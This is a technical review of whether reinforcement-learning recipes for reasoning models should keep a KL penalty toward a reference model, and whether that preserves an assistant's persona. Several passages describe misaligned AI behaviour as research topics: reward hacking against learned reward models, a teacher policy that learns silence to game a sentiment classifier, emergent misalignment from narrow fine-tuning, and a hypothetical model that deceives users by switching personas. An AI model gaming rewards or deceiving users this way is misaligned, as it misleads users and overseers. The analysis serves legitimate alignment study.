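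This is because the reference model predicts each token from the tokens before it. At first it gives the coach's phrasing a low probability, so using that phrasing adds to the KL divergence. Once a few sentences read like the coach, the reference model also gives the coach's phrasing a high probability, and the remaining tokens add almost nothing. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, 4.6 nats averages 0.00046 nats per token, which is easy to overlook on a training chart.

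Multiplying the bound by β converts it to units of reward. The lower β in the table, 0.001, is the smallest value that *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* tested.

| Persona's weight in the reference | Most it can cost (nats) | In reward, β = 0.04 | In reward, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.55 | 0.014 |
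| One in a billion | 20.7 | 0.83 | 0.021 |

At β = 0.04, then, a switch to a 1% persona offsets the KL penalty if it raises the success rate by 18 percentage points. At β = 0.001, half a point is enough. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the actual thresholds are at most half of these. It also averages over tokens, but it does so for both the reward term and the penalty, so the tradeoff between reward and total divergence stays the same for responses of equal length.

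As with algebra and diagrams, any positive β favours keeping the reference's proportions among equally correct answers, so a small penalty doesn't mean that the model will switch personas. Suppose the personas are distinguishable and two policies are always correct, but one always writes as the coach and the other keeps the tilted weights. The first scores 0.088 less than the second at β = 0.04, and 0.002 less at β = 0.001. So at small β the penalty only weakly opposes a change of persona that earns no extra reward, and a noticeably better score for the new persona outweighs it.

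### Base models and chat models as references

A base model has learned to write as many different people. *The Persona Selection Model* notes that it can already serve as a crude assistant if the prompt is formatted as a dialogue, particularly after some examples of a helpful character. It also cites a study by Lu and colleagues that found a direction in chat models' activations that tracks how assistant-like the current character is, and found the same direction in the corresponding base models. The Assistant is thus one of the characters a base model can write, but a bare mathematics problem gives the model little reason to write as the Assistant rather than as a textbook author or a forum regular.

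A KL penalty toward a base model can work against the persona a developer wants to keep. Suppose a model trained to be the Assistant starts reinforcement learning with the original base model as its reference, and the base model gives the Assistant 10% of the weight on the training prompts. Remaining wholly the Assistant then adds up to 2.3 nats of KL divergence to every response, so the penalty favours shifting some weight back to the base model's other personas.

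A chat model is a much more specific reference than a base model. Its fine-tuning has concentrated the weight on one character, and a rival character might be left with one part in a billion, though that figure is invented and the true one will vary from prompt to prompt. At that weight, the ln(1/w) bound for the rival rises from 4.6 nats to 20.7. Marks and colleagues mention that asking an assistant to repeat a single word many times can make it drop its character and produce something like raw pretraining text, so even a well-trained chat model may give rival characters considerable weight on an odd enough prompt.

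So staying close to the reference model means staying close to the Assistant only if the reference model was reliably the Assistant on those prompts. Also, ln(1/w) is only an upper bound on a rival persona's KL divergence from the reference. The divergence is smaller, possibly much smaller, if the rival writes much like the Assistant, and different characters could easily write similar mathematics solutions.

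### Mathematics prompts and ordinary conversation

The penalty covers only the mathematics and code prompts that a reasoning model trains on, and a change of character can be almost invisible on those.

In an example with invented numbers, two tutors write nearly identical mathematics solutions, but the kind one adds an encouraging remark to 6% of them and the cold one to 4%. When a student is upset, the kind tutor offers comfort 95% of the time and the cold one 5%. Replacing the kind tutor with the cold one produces a KL divergence of 2.65 nats in conversations with upset students, but only 0.004 nats on mathematics problems. With β at 0.04, the penalty for this change lowers the objective by only 0.00016 in mathematics training. Using a chat model as the reference doesn't help here, because the penalty applies only to differences that appear in the training responses.

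The verifier doesn't reward coldness either, so this change would have to be a side effect of learning mathematics, through parameters that the model also uses in conversation. Mathematics training could leave the model's conversation unchanged if it used separate parameters for the two, but if a single internal setting controlled its character everywhere, any change to that setting would affect both.

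Real models seem to lie somewhere in between. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activations. The shifts on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts overlapped moderately to strongly, after controlling for the overlap expected from random vectors. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong examples of runs that learned the narrow task equally well with less damage to broad alignment. This suggests the side effects are hard to avoid by changing the schedule alone. But they studied emergent misalignment, where the training data, unlike a correct proof, display a bad character.

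Marks and colleagues give one example in which the Assistant's character affects text outside its own replies and one in which it does not. In the first, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads assigned the Assistant a task it likes and tails one it dislikes, and had the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, its base model typically gave each side about half the probability, so training that targeted the Assistant's replies had also changed how the model writes users' words. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting and continued it as the contents of a notebook file, much as a base model might.

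### Closeness to an imitator

A base model is only an estimate of the people whose writing it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a model close to that estimate doesn't keep it close to the people.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a trusted person never does a certain thing, but a model trained to imitate that person does it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it and incurs no KL penalty. Yet the divergence from the policy to the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the person never would. Imitation training reduces only the divergence from the person to the imitator.

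Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every computable model of its data and gives a model whose program is L bits long a prior weight of $2^{-L}$. Any model of a trustworthy person can be altered by adding an instruction to behave as before until some event E happens, and to pursue near-maximal reward from then on. If the reward and the event are simple, the instruction adds only a small number of bits, Δ. Until E happens, the altered model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so no amount of data can lower its weight relative to the original's. The predictor must therefore keep roughly a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its weight on altered models.

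This is the ln(1/w) argument again, but with a guaranteed minimum for w, so adopting the altered behaviour takes at most about 0.69Δ nats of KL divergence. If Δ is 30 bits, the minimum w is about one in a billion and the limit is 20.8 nats. More training data helps only by using up simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extraordinarily slowly as data is added.

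They looked for the same pattern in a real model. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, played both the teacher and the student in a conversation, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to get cheerful replies, as scored by a sentiment classifier. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy or failed to learn at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation.

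With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5). The first few empty messages used up some of the budget, but after them the base model also assigned high probability to silence, so later ones added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. A language model acting as judge preferred the untrained base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget, which lowers the average divergence per token, did not make empty messages less frequent, and at 20 nats it made them more frequent.

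The experiment supports the claim about one-off increases in KL divergence well, but it supports the larger theory less well, as Cohen and colleagues partly acknowledge. The theorem relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple because it is optimal, whereas silence is a simple behaviour that happens to score well. A 10-nat budget corresponds to behaviour found about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that silent teachers are that common, so they infer that the policy has moved further from real conversations than from the base model. That is a reasonable guess about the training data, but they didn't count how often silent teachers appear in it. The experiment also doesn't show how large the KL divergence of the same silence would be from a chat model.

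The KL budgets are realistic for a small β. At β = 0.04, a divergence of 20 nats incurs a penalty of 0.8, so a policy could still increase its total reward by going from failure to reliable success. The theorem seems less pressing for mathematics problems, since few involve anything like an unprecedented event. It matters more for agents that work in changing environments and may meet situations unlike any in the training data.

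Cohen and colleagues would keep KL as the measure but change the reference. They show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse even with a perfectly trustworthy reference, because only the reward-maximising actions could become more likely. Their proposed reference is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading ones, every policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate the imitator, and it would sometimes decline to act.

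### When a strong penalty does restrict the persona

Everything so far has concerned small values of β or references with weight on many characters. A strong penalty toward a well-trained chat model is another matter, and here the mathematics gives a guarantee. (This derivation, too, is original.) With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can gain more than 1 over the reference. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective must therefore satisfy

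$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{1}{\beta}$$

on average over the training prompts. At β = 0.001 this allows 1,000 nats, which rules out nothing of interest. At 0.04 it allows 25, still enough for a complete switch to a one-in-a-billion persona. At β = 1 it allows 1 nat. If responses reveal their persona, a 1-nat limit lets a character with 1% of the reference's weight rise to at most 36% of responses, and a one-in-a-billion character to at most 6%.

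The limit on KL divergence is an average over prompts, so a policy could diverge from the base model by 20 nats on a twentieth of them and not at all on the rest. A strong penalty also limits learning. At β = 1, the odds of a correct answer can rise only 2.7-fold.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) support this experimentally in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned aligned models on data that normally cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code and harmful medical advice. Adding a KL penalty toward the original model was quite effective at preventing the misalignment, and the responses stayed coherent. They computed the penalty only on the narrow training data, yet it also protected the model's answers to general questions. This is the best evidence here that anchoring a model on one kind of prompt can preserve its persona on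 other kinds.

As the theory predicts, the penalty also kept the models from properly learning the narrow behaviour, and they did poorly on a harmless synthetic arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that the protection is fragile, since misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty.

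Their result may not carry over to mathematics. Harmful medical advice itself displays a bad character, so a penalty on those training responses directly opposes the change, but a correct math solution displays hardly any character. Most of these experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on responses from a dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own responses.

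### Behaviour outside the mixture

The calculations treat a trained model as a blend of characters from the reference model, perhaps with improved skills. People disagree about whether a model still fits this description after heavy reinforcement learning.

The formula doesn't show whether tilting preserves the persona. A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so any behaviour can be written as a reweighting of the reference. If the friendly tutor would write a particular solution once in a million attempts, tilting can make it the usual answer. Whether the result still counts as the tutor depends on how the network produces the text, and we can't determine that from the probabilities alone.

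*The Persona Selection Model* gives reasons to expect the characters to survive. A model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to pursue goals of its own, and training tends to reuse existing mechanisms before building new ones. Studies comparing models before and after post-training find that most internal features carry over; in one, under 1% were new. In the strictest version of this view, fine-tuning only conditions the base model, as a Bayesian observer updates on evidence. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, partly because of those few new features.

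The first argument against the theory is that reinforcement learning can certainly create goal-directed behaviour without drawing on any persona. Networks that started from random parameters learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate. It is unclear how much of this happens when the network starts as a language model, and the evidence on new skills is mixed. In one study cited by Marks and colleagues, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining; in another, small models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Unreadable reasoning traces may not show that the characters are gone. People in the training text think in ordinary language, but a model might treat its reasoning as mere computation and not as something the Assistant is saying, so Marks and colleagues consider it unclear whether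 their account predicts readable traces.

In a middle case, every response comes from a recognisable character, but the choice among characters serves a purpose that none of them has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to be Alice in general and Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know and Alice never gets the question, so the system deceives its users although neither character lies. The KL penalty for this switch would be small. If Olympics questions made up 1% of the training prompts and the reference model gave Bob a 1% probability on them, the switch would add at most 0.046 nats to the average KL divergence.

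## Developers' reports: who dropped the penalty and why

Developers who removed the KL penalty wanted to train more accurate models faster and with less compute. Three papers from March 2025 contain most of their arguments, and all three describe training that started from base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

In *DAPO* (2025), ByteDance and Tsinghua University report training a 32-billion-parameter model to score 50% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition maths problems. They briefly argue that the KL penalty is unnecessary for this kind of training, because RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began, while a model learning to reason at length can diverge a great deal from its initial distribution.

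In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, and set β to 0 throughout. They argue that in RLHF the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. A rule that compares the final answer with the correct one stays accurate however far the policy moves, so they see no need for the penalty. They add that training without a reference model saves memory and computation and may also improve performance.

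For the claim about performance, they cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, in which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Hu and colleagues compared subtracting the KL penalty from the reward, adding it to the loss, and leaving it out. The run without the penalty was the most stable and scored highest. Hu and colleagues also say the penalty slows training, uses computation and gives developers more settings to tune.

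In these runs a penalty would have measured distance from a base model, so it would have had no finished Assistant persona to preserve. But the Qwen2.5 base models may already have behaved somewhat like assistants. When Liu and colleagues gave them mathematics questions without dialogue formatting, the models answered every one, while DeepSeek's base model often continued the text instead. Liu and colleagues suspect this came from the pretraining data, which for the mathematics versions included question–answer pairs from a chat model.

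The practice then spread to models that already had a finished Assistant persona. Z.ai's report *GLM-5* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on conversation, role-play, reasoning and coding, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with no KL term. The only reason it gives for omitting the term is faster improvement. The natural reference here would have been a chat model, so a KL term could have protected a persona.

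### How far reasoning has to move

ByteDance's argument for dropping the KL penalty works only if good reasoning lies too far from the initial model for a penalised policy to reach, because the mere fact that a model can move far doesn't justify letting it do so.

Long responses make this more plausible. At β = 0.04, the 1/β limit on how far a policy can usefully diverge from the reference is 25 nats, or 0.05 nats per token over a 500-token solution. *DAPO* allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and at that length the limit is only 0.0012 nats per token. (GRPO rescales rewards, which loosens these limits somewhat.) If the new reasoning differed from the reference by just 0.01 nats at every token, the penalty on a full-length response would be about 8 units of reward, far more than the reward for a correct answer.

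But the difference probably doesn't stay constant. Like a switch of persona, an unfamiliar way of reasoning can add a lot of divergence when it begins and little as it continues. The reference may also reason this way already. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics questions, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. If training only makes such passages common, the required divergence is modest. Always giving a kind of response that the reference gives once in 1,000 attempts requires 6.9 nats of divergence, which reduces the reward by 0.28 at β = 0.04 and by 0.007 at β = 0.001.

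Some of the policy's distance from the reference model may have nothing to do with reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five benchmarks on bare questions, and 0.0% when they wrapped the questions in R1-Zero's dialogue template. A developer who trains with that template must first undo the damage from the formatting, but a KL penalty would pull the policy back toward a model that gets almost everything wrong with that template.

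So the argument works against a strong penalty toward a fixed base model, but much less well against a weak one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that a policy can come close to the best achievable reward only if the weight on a penalty toward the base model is no larger than roughly the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. It proposes keeping a penalty and updating the reference. ByteDance's results don't settle the question. The table of improvements in ByteDance's paper runs from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50% after five changes, and removing the KL term is not one of them.

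### What a verifier protects against

The argument from verifiers starts from a problem in RLHF. Without a KL penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones trained to imitate it. As a policy optimised against a small model moved away from its starting point, the score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell.

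A program that compares two integers doesn't degrade in this way, so Liu and colleagues are largely right about competition mathematics. Developers get this reliability partly by choosing their questions. ByteDance rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because these were hard to evaluate with their rule.

Even then, a rule rejects some correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a hybrid verifier in which a language model rechecks the answers the rule rejected. The hybrid recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were right. Wrongly rejected answers waste training signal, but they are harder to exploit than wrongly accepted ones because they only withhold reward.

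Outside mathematics and code, the verifier is often another language model. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) warns that training against a model's judgement brings back RLHF's exposure to reward hacking. Z.ai used judge models for some of GLM-5's reasoning problems. In a later stage covering general conversation, it combined rules with two kinds of learned reward model and acknowledged that one of them is more susceptible to hacking.

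Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mixture of rewards. Moonshot uses rules to score tasks with checkable solutions and language models to grade general tasks for qualities such as helpfulness and an appropriate level of detail. It varies the grading criteria to make the reward harder to hack. The training objective has no fixed reference model even though part of the reward is learned, so the reliability of verifiers can't fully explain that choice.

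For a persona, the more important limitation is that a verifier checks only answers, not character. Liu and colleagues consider only whether the reward stays accurate. But the penalty also favors some responses over others that earn the same reward, and even a perfect verifier would not do this. In a mild case of unrewarded quality slipping, ByteDance found that its model's very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, and it changed how the loss weights tokens partly to discourage them.

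### Memory and computation

A reference model takes up memory and must process every sampled response. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. By the usual estimate, the extra pass through the reference needs about a third as much arithmetic as training on the same response. The pass takes a smaller share of the elapsed time when generation is the slow step, as it usually is with long responses. Saving this memory and computation is worthwhile for a small group. Liu and colleagues completed their main run in 27 hours on eight GPUs.

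Saving computing resources is unlikely to be the only reason developers dropped the penalty. Hu and colleagues dropped the reference model but kept PPO's value network, which they initialised from the same Qwen2.5 model as the policy and had to train, whereas a reference model only has to be run. Z.ai finished GLM-5 by distilling from several of its earlier checkpoints, which it had to run as teachers. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party research notes on a later Moonshot model, describes distillation from nine separately trained experts. These developers evidently use extra models when they expect a benefit.

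Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also removes nearly all the extra memory needed for the reference model, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Switching off the added weights recovers the reference model without a second copy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) combined LoRA with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) on grade-school mathematics problems.

### Speed of learning

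The claim that the penalty slows learning has the most direct support, because Hu and colleagues tested it. The other papers add little, since Liu and colleagues cite Hu's comparison and Z.ai mentions faster improvement only in a single clause.

At the first update the policy and the reference are identical, so the gradient of the KL term is zero and the penalty can't slow learning. Its pull grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At the exact optimum a small β reduces accuracy very little, so if a weak penalty does serious harm, the harm must arise during training, before the policy reaches that optimum.

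One possible source is the way GRPO estimates the KL divergence. Its estimator, which comes from Schulman, is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the current policy, but in practice the tokens come from the snapshot that generated the batch. For a token with probability 0.1 under the reference, 0.01 under the snapshot and 0.001 under the current policy, the estimator gives a value of 94.4. The snapshot produces this token ten times as often as the current policy would, so the value gets ten times the weight it should.

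In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek multiplies the estimate by the ratio of the current probability to the snapshot's, which lowers the estimate to 9.4 in this example. This correction makes the gradient unbiased, and DeepSeek reports that it helps training converge stably. Developers who compared training with an uncorrected penalty to training without one may have been measuring the effects of the estimator's faults as well as the effects of the penalty.

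DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength varies by domain. In mathematics, for instance, a weak penalty or none can give better results. This fits the March 2025 papers' results, which came mostly from training on mathematics, but it suggests that a setting chosen on mathematics may be wrong for conversation.

### Recipes that kept the penalty

DeepSeek never dropped the penalty entirely. Hu and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 among the reasoning models that used KL regularisation, so strong reasoning evidently doesn't require removing it. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek periodically refreshed the reference model, which relaxes the constraint over a long training run.

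Smaller projects continued to use a fixed reference in 2026. *ReviewGuard* (2026) describes a model trained to assist with peer review. Its developers set β to 0.1 and used the frozen model from their first training stage as the reference, to preserve that model's abilities and prevent over-optimisation of the reward. *SciLENS* (2026), a recipe for agents that search scientific literature, includes a KL term to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Character could suffer from the same forgetting, but neither paper mentions protecting it.

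*DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, sets β to 0 and says that clipping prevents excessive deviation from the reference policy. This is wrong because clipping limits only the distance from a recent snapshot of the policy. Huang and colleagues observe that there is little consensus, even among the leading open recipes, on which objective to optimise.

### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

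Much of the work in newer recipes goes into limiting a different distance, the one between the policy being updated and the policy that generated the responses. Ordinary clipping roughly limits this distance if the policy receives several updates per batch. ByteDance made 16 updates per batch, while Hu and colleagues made only one, so clipping had no effect in their runs. They had no KL term either, so a low learning rate was the main restraint on the policy.

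The two policies can differ even before any update, because developers usually generate responses with software built for fast inference and compute gradients with different software. Small numerical differences between the two programs change token probabilities. In Z.ai's GLM-5, part of the attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions, and some fast implementations didn't always select the same ones. When Z.ai trained the model with those implementations, performance collapsed within a few steps. Z.ai fixed the problem by using a slightly slower implementation that always made the same selection.

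IcePop, which a September 2025 post introduced according to the reference list of *Stale but Stable* (2026), deals with the remaining mismatch token by token. In Z.ai's version, the algorithm divides the probability that the training software gives a token by the probability that the inference software gave it, with the same weights in both:

$$m_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}(y_t)},\qquad \text{weight}_t=\begin{cases}m_t & \text{if } \tfrac12\le m_t\le 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

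If the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, their ratio is 1.5, and the token stays in the update with that weight. If they are 0.30 and 0.10, the ratio is 3, and the token is dropped. The original IcePop objective also had a KL term. Z.ai removed it, but the *SciLENS* recipe includes it.

The gap is much wider for agents that use tools. An agent fixing a software bug may read files, run tests and try again many times, and some attempts take far longer than others. If training waited for the slowest attempt, most of the hardware would sit idle, so Z.ai generates attempts continuously on one set of GPUs while it trains on another, and periodically copies the new weights across. By the time an attempt ends, several versions of the model may have written parts of it, and the current policy may differ from all of them.

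Small differences also compound over long attempts. If the current policy gave each of 10,000 tokens a probability 0.1% higher than the sampling policy did, the whole sequence would be about 22,000 times as probable. In practice, the differences partly cancel, but a few large ones can still dominate an update.

Storing every old version to calculate exact ratios would be impractical, so Z.ai records each token's probability when it is generated. It ignores any token whose probability has since changed by more than a set proportion in either direction, and discards whole attempts that began under a version that is too old. Moonshot uses a similar mask for Kimi K2.5 and found it essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

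The Kimi recipe has a penalty as well. Writing ρ for a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the previous one, and r̄ for the average reward of the responses to the same problem, Moonshot maximises an average over tokens of

$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t)\,(r-\bar r)-\tau\,(\ln\rho_t)^2$$

The second term grows as the policy moves away from the one that produced the batch. For small changes, its average is about 2τ times the KL divergence between the two policies, and Huang and colleagues analyse losses of this family as implicit KL regularisation toward the latest policy. Kimi K2.5 therefore has a penalty, although it has no fixed reference. The earlier model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) used the optimisation method of Kimi k1.5, which also samples from the previous policy, according to a summary, also titled *Kimi K2*, on Aakash Kumar Nain's website.

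Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also question whether the probability ratio is the right thing to limit. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, they point out that this restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little. Suppose one token rises from 1% to 1.3%, and another falls from 90% to 75%. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping stops the first change, whose ratio is 1.3, and permits the second, whose ratio is 0.83. Yet if we count only two outcomes, that token or any other, the KL divergence is 0.0004 nats for the first change and 0.07 for the second.

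Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), introduced in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits the divergence directly. It leaves a token out of the update if

$$\hat A_t(\rho_t-1)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad D_t>\delta$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence between the sampling and current policies at that position and δ is the limit. The first condition holds when the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. DPPO therefore keeps updates that bring the policy back, whereas Moonshot's mask drops a token outside the range whichever way the update would move it. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) defends keeping corrective updates, but questions whether one token's ratio reliably shows if an update will increase the divergence. The choice seems to matter in practice. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which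 treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one method, reports that results are highly sensitive to the measure of divergence and to how developers estimate it.

Limits of this kind can be necessary even in small experiments. *Target Policy Optimization* trained models from scratch using GRPO with a β = 0.04 penalty toward the policy that had sampled each batch. When reward came only at the end of a task, errors increased over training without the penalty. But none of these limits keeps a persona fixed, because they measure change from the policy that sampled the current batch, and that policy is newer with each batch.

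| Recipe | Date | Starting model | β | Reference | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 | None | Long reasoning can move far from the initial model |
| Liu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 0 | None | Verifier stays accurate; saves memory and computation |
| Hu and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Qwen2.5 base models | 0 | None | Penalty slows learning and adds cost and tuning |
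| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Dec 2025 | DeepSeek's own model | Varies by domain; weak or 0 for mathematics | GRPO's reference model | Domains benefit from different strengths |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Feb 2026 | Own fine-tuned chat model | 0 | None | Faster improvement |
| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Feb 2026 | Own fine-tuned chat model | Squared log ratio, weighted by τ | Previous policy | Mask keeps long tool use stable |
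| *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO baseline | Apr 2026 | Models trained from scratch | 0.04 | Sampling policy | Allows stable reuse of each batch |
| *ReviewGuard* | Jun 2026 | Own first-stage model | 0.1 | Frozen first-stage model | Preserves abilities; prevents over-optimisation |

### What closed laboratories withhold

All of these recipes come from developers who publish their methods. In 2025, ByteDance and Tsinghua complained that OpenAI had concealed key technical details in its post about its reasoning model o1, and that even DeepSeek had left some out of its report on R1. For a closed model, an outsider generally can't tell whether training included a KL penalty or how large β was. It is also unclear whether the reference was a base model or a finished assistant, whether the developers reset it, and whether they computed the penalty on ordinary conversations as well as on mathematics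 and code. A closed chat model's steady character is therefore not evidence either that a penalty preserved it or that it survived without one.

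## Controlled comparisons: accuracy and stability with and without the penalty

A developer can test the claim that the penalty slows learning by training the same model twice on the same data and changing only the penalty. Few groups have published such tests, and the results disagree. The studies differed in run length, starting model and β, and the most common implementations of the penalty don't follow the gradient of the KL divergence.

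### Comparisons on reasoning problems

Hu and colleagues, whose comparison Liu and colleagues relied on, trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without a penalty. They tracked average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The run without a penalty scored higher, and its responses kept growing longer. Hu and colleagues also tested a KL term in the loss on a version of Llama 3.1 that had already been trained on worked reasoning, and again training went best without it. They present both results as curves and do not state β, so a weaker penalty might have done as well as none.

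*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, describes a similar result from Skywork-OR1, a project that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With a KL term in the loss, the policy's divergence from the reference soon fell towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off. This fits poorly with ByteDance's argument that good reasoning lies far from the initial model, because this initial model had already learned to reason from R1. More likely, the penalty was too strong. The survey also lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which kept the term and improved substantially.

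In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to removing the penalty. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that reads both images and text, on 20,000 questions. MathVista and MathVerse both test mathematics with images, and the four indented rows are parts of MathVista.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, overall | 57.8 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
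| – Statistical reasoning | 73.8 | 78.1 | 69.4 |
| – Arithmetic reasoning | 51.0 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| – Visual question answering | 47.5 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| – Textbook questions | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| MathVerse | 35.0 | 38.9 | 37.5 |

Of the four parts, only statistical reasoning shows a large gap, where the penalised model did worse than before training. The table has no error bars, so it's hard to know how much of the gap is noise.

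The order of the two runs also changed over time. The one without the penalty learned faster at first, but later its MathVista accuracy fell while the penalised run kept improving slowly. It also did worse on general multimodal benchmarks, and its accuracy varied more during training. Hong and colleagues blame forgetting. The table hides the decline, probably because it lists each run's peak. (For a third variant, the score in the same table equals the peak given elsewhere in the paper.)

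That third variant keeps the penalty but weakens it on correct answers to hard questions. If a fraction d of the group's responses is wrong, the correct responses get a penalty weight of

$$\beta\,\big(1-e^{\,e(d-1)}\big)$$

The multiplier is 0.74 when four of eight responses are wrong and 0.29 when seven are. This fits the odds formula, under which a fixed β limits success most on problems the reference model rarely solves. The variant reached 66.1% on MathVista, ahead of both ordinary runs. But replacing the curve with a straight line, 1 − d, gave only 63.5%, slightly below the run with no penalty. The advantage over no penalty therefore depends on a well-chosen curve, and Hong and colleagues tested the curves on the same benchmark they used to report the result.

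*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) covers the widest range of β. It reports results for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 7,500 competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In the stable configurations, performance fell as β rose. All of these values are above the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so the sweep provides little evidence about very weak penalties.

### Comparisons with out-of-date samples

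The penalty looks more useful when the responses come from an older version of the policy. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 models on command-line tasks. An attempt could include 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens, and the policy being trained could be up to four steps ahead of the version that generated the attempts. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. According to a lecture by Lambert, a co-author, a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe dropped it (β = 0). The lecture doesn't give the size of either effect.

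Ivison and colleagues made training stable in other ways. They computed the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, which reduced the mismatch between training and inference software. They also sampled larger groups and made the agents' sandboxes more reliable. Reducing sandbox noise could allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. A KL penalty doesn't fix any of these faults, but it can limit how far the bad updates they cause move the policy. Lambert adds that the instability was absent in tasks with fewer than five assistant turns and grew in tasks with more than ten.

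How developers choose a checkpoint also affects how useful the penalty looks. Ivison and colleagues evaluated every 100 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best score on one of their two benchmarks. If a run collapses at step 350, the reported model can come from step 300, and its score won't show the benefit of a penalty that softens the collapse. Selecting this way is reasonable for someone who wants the best agent, but it favours β = 0 when the penalty mainly helps late in the run.

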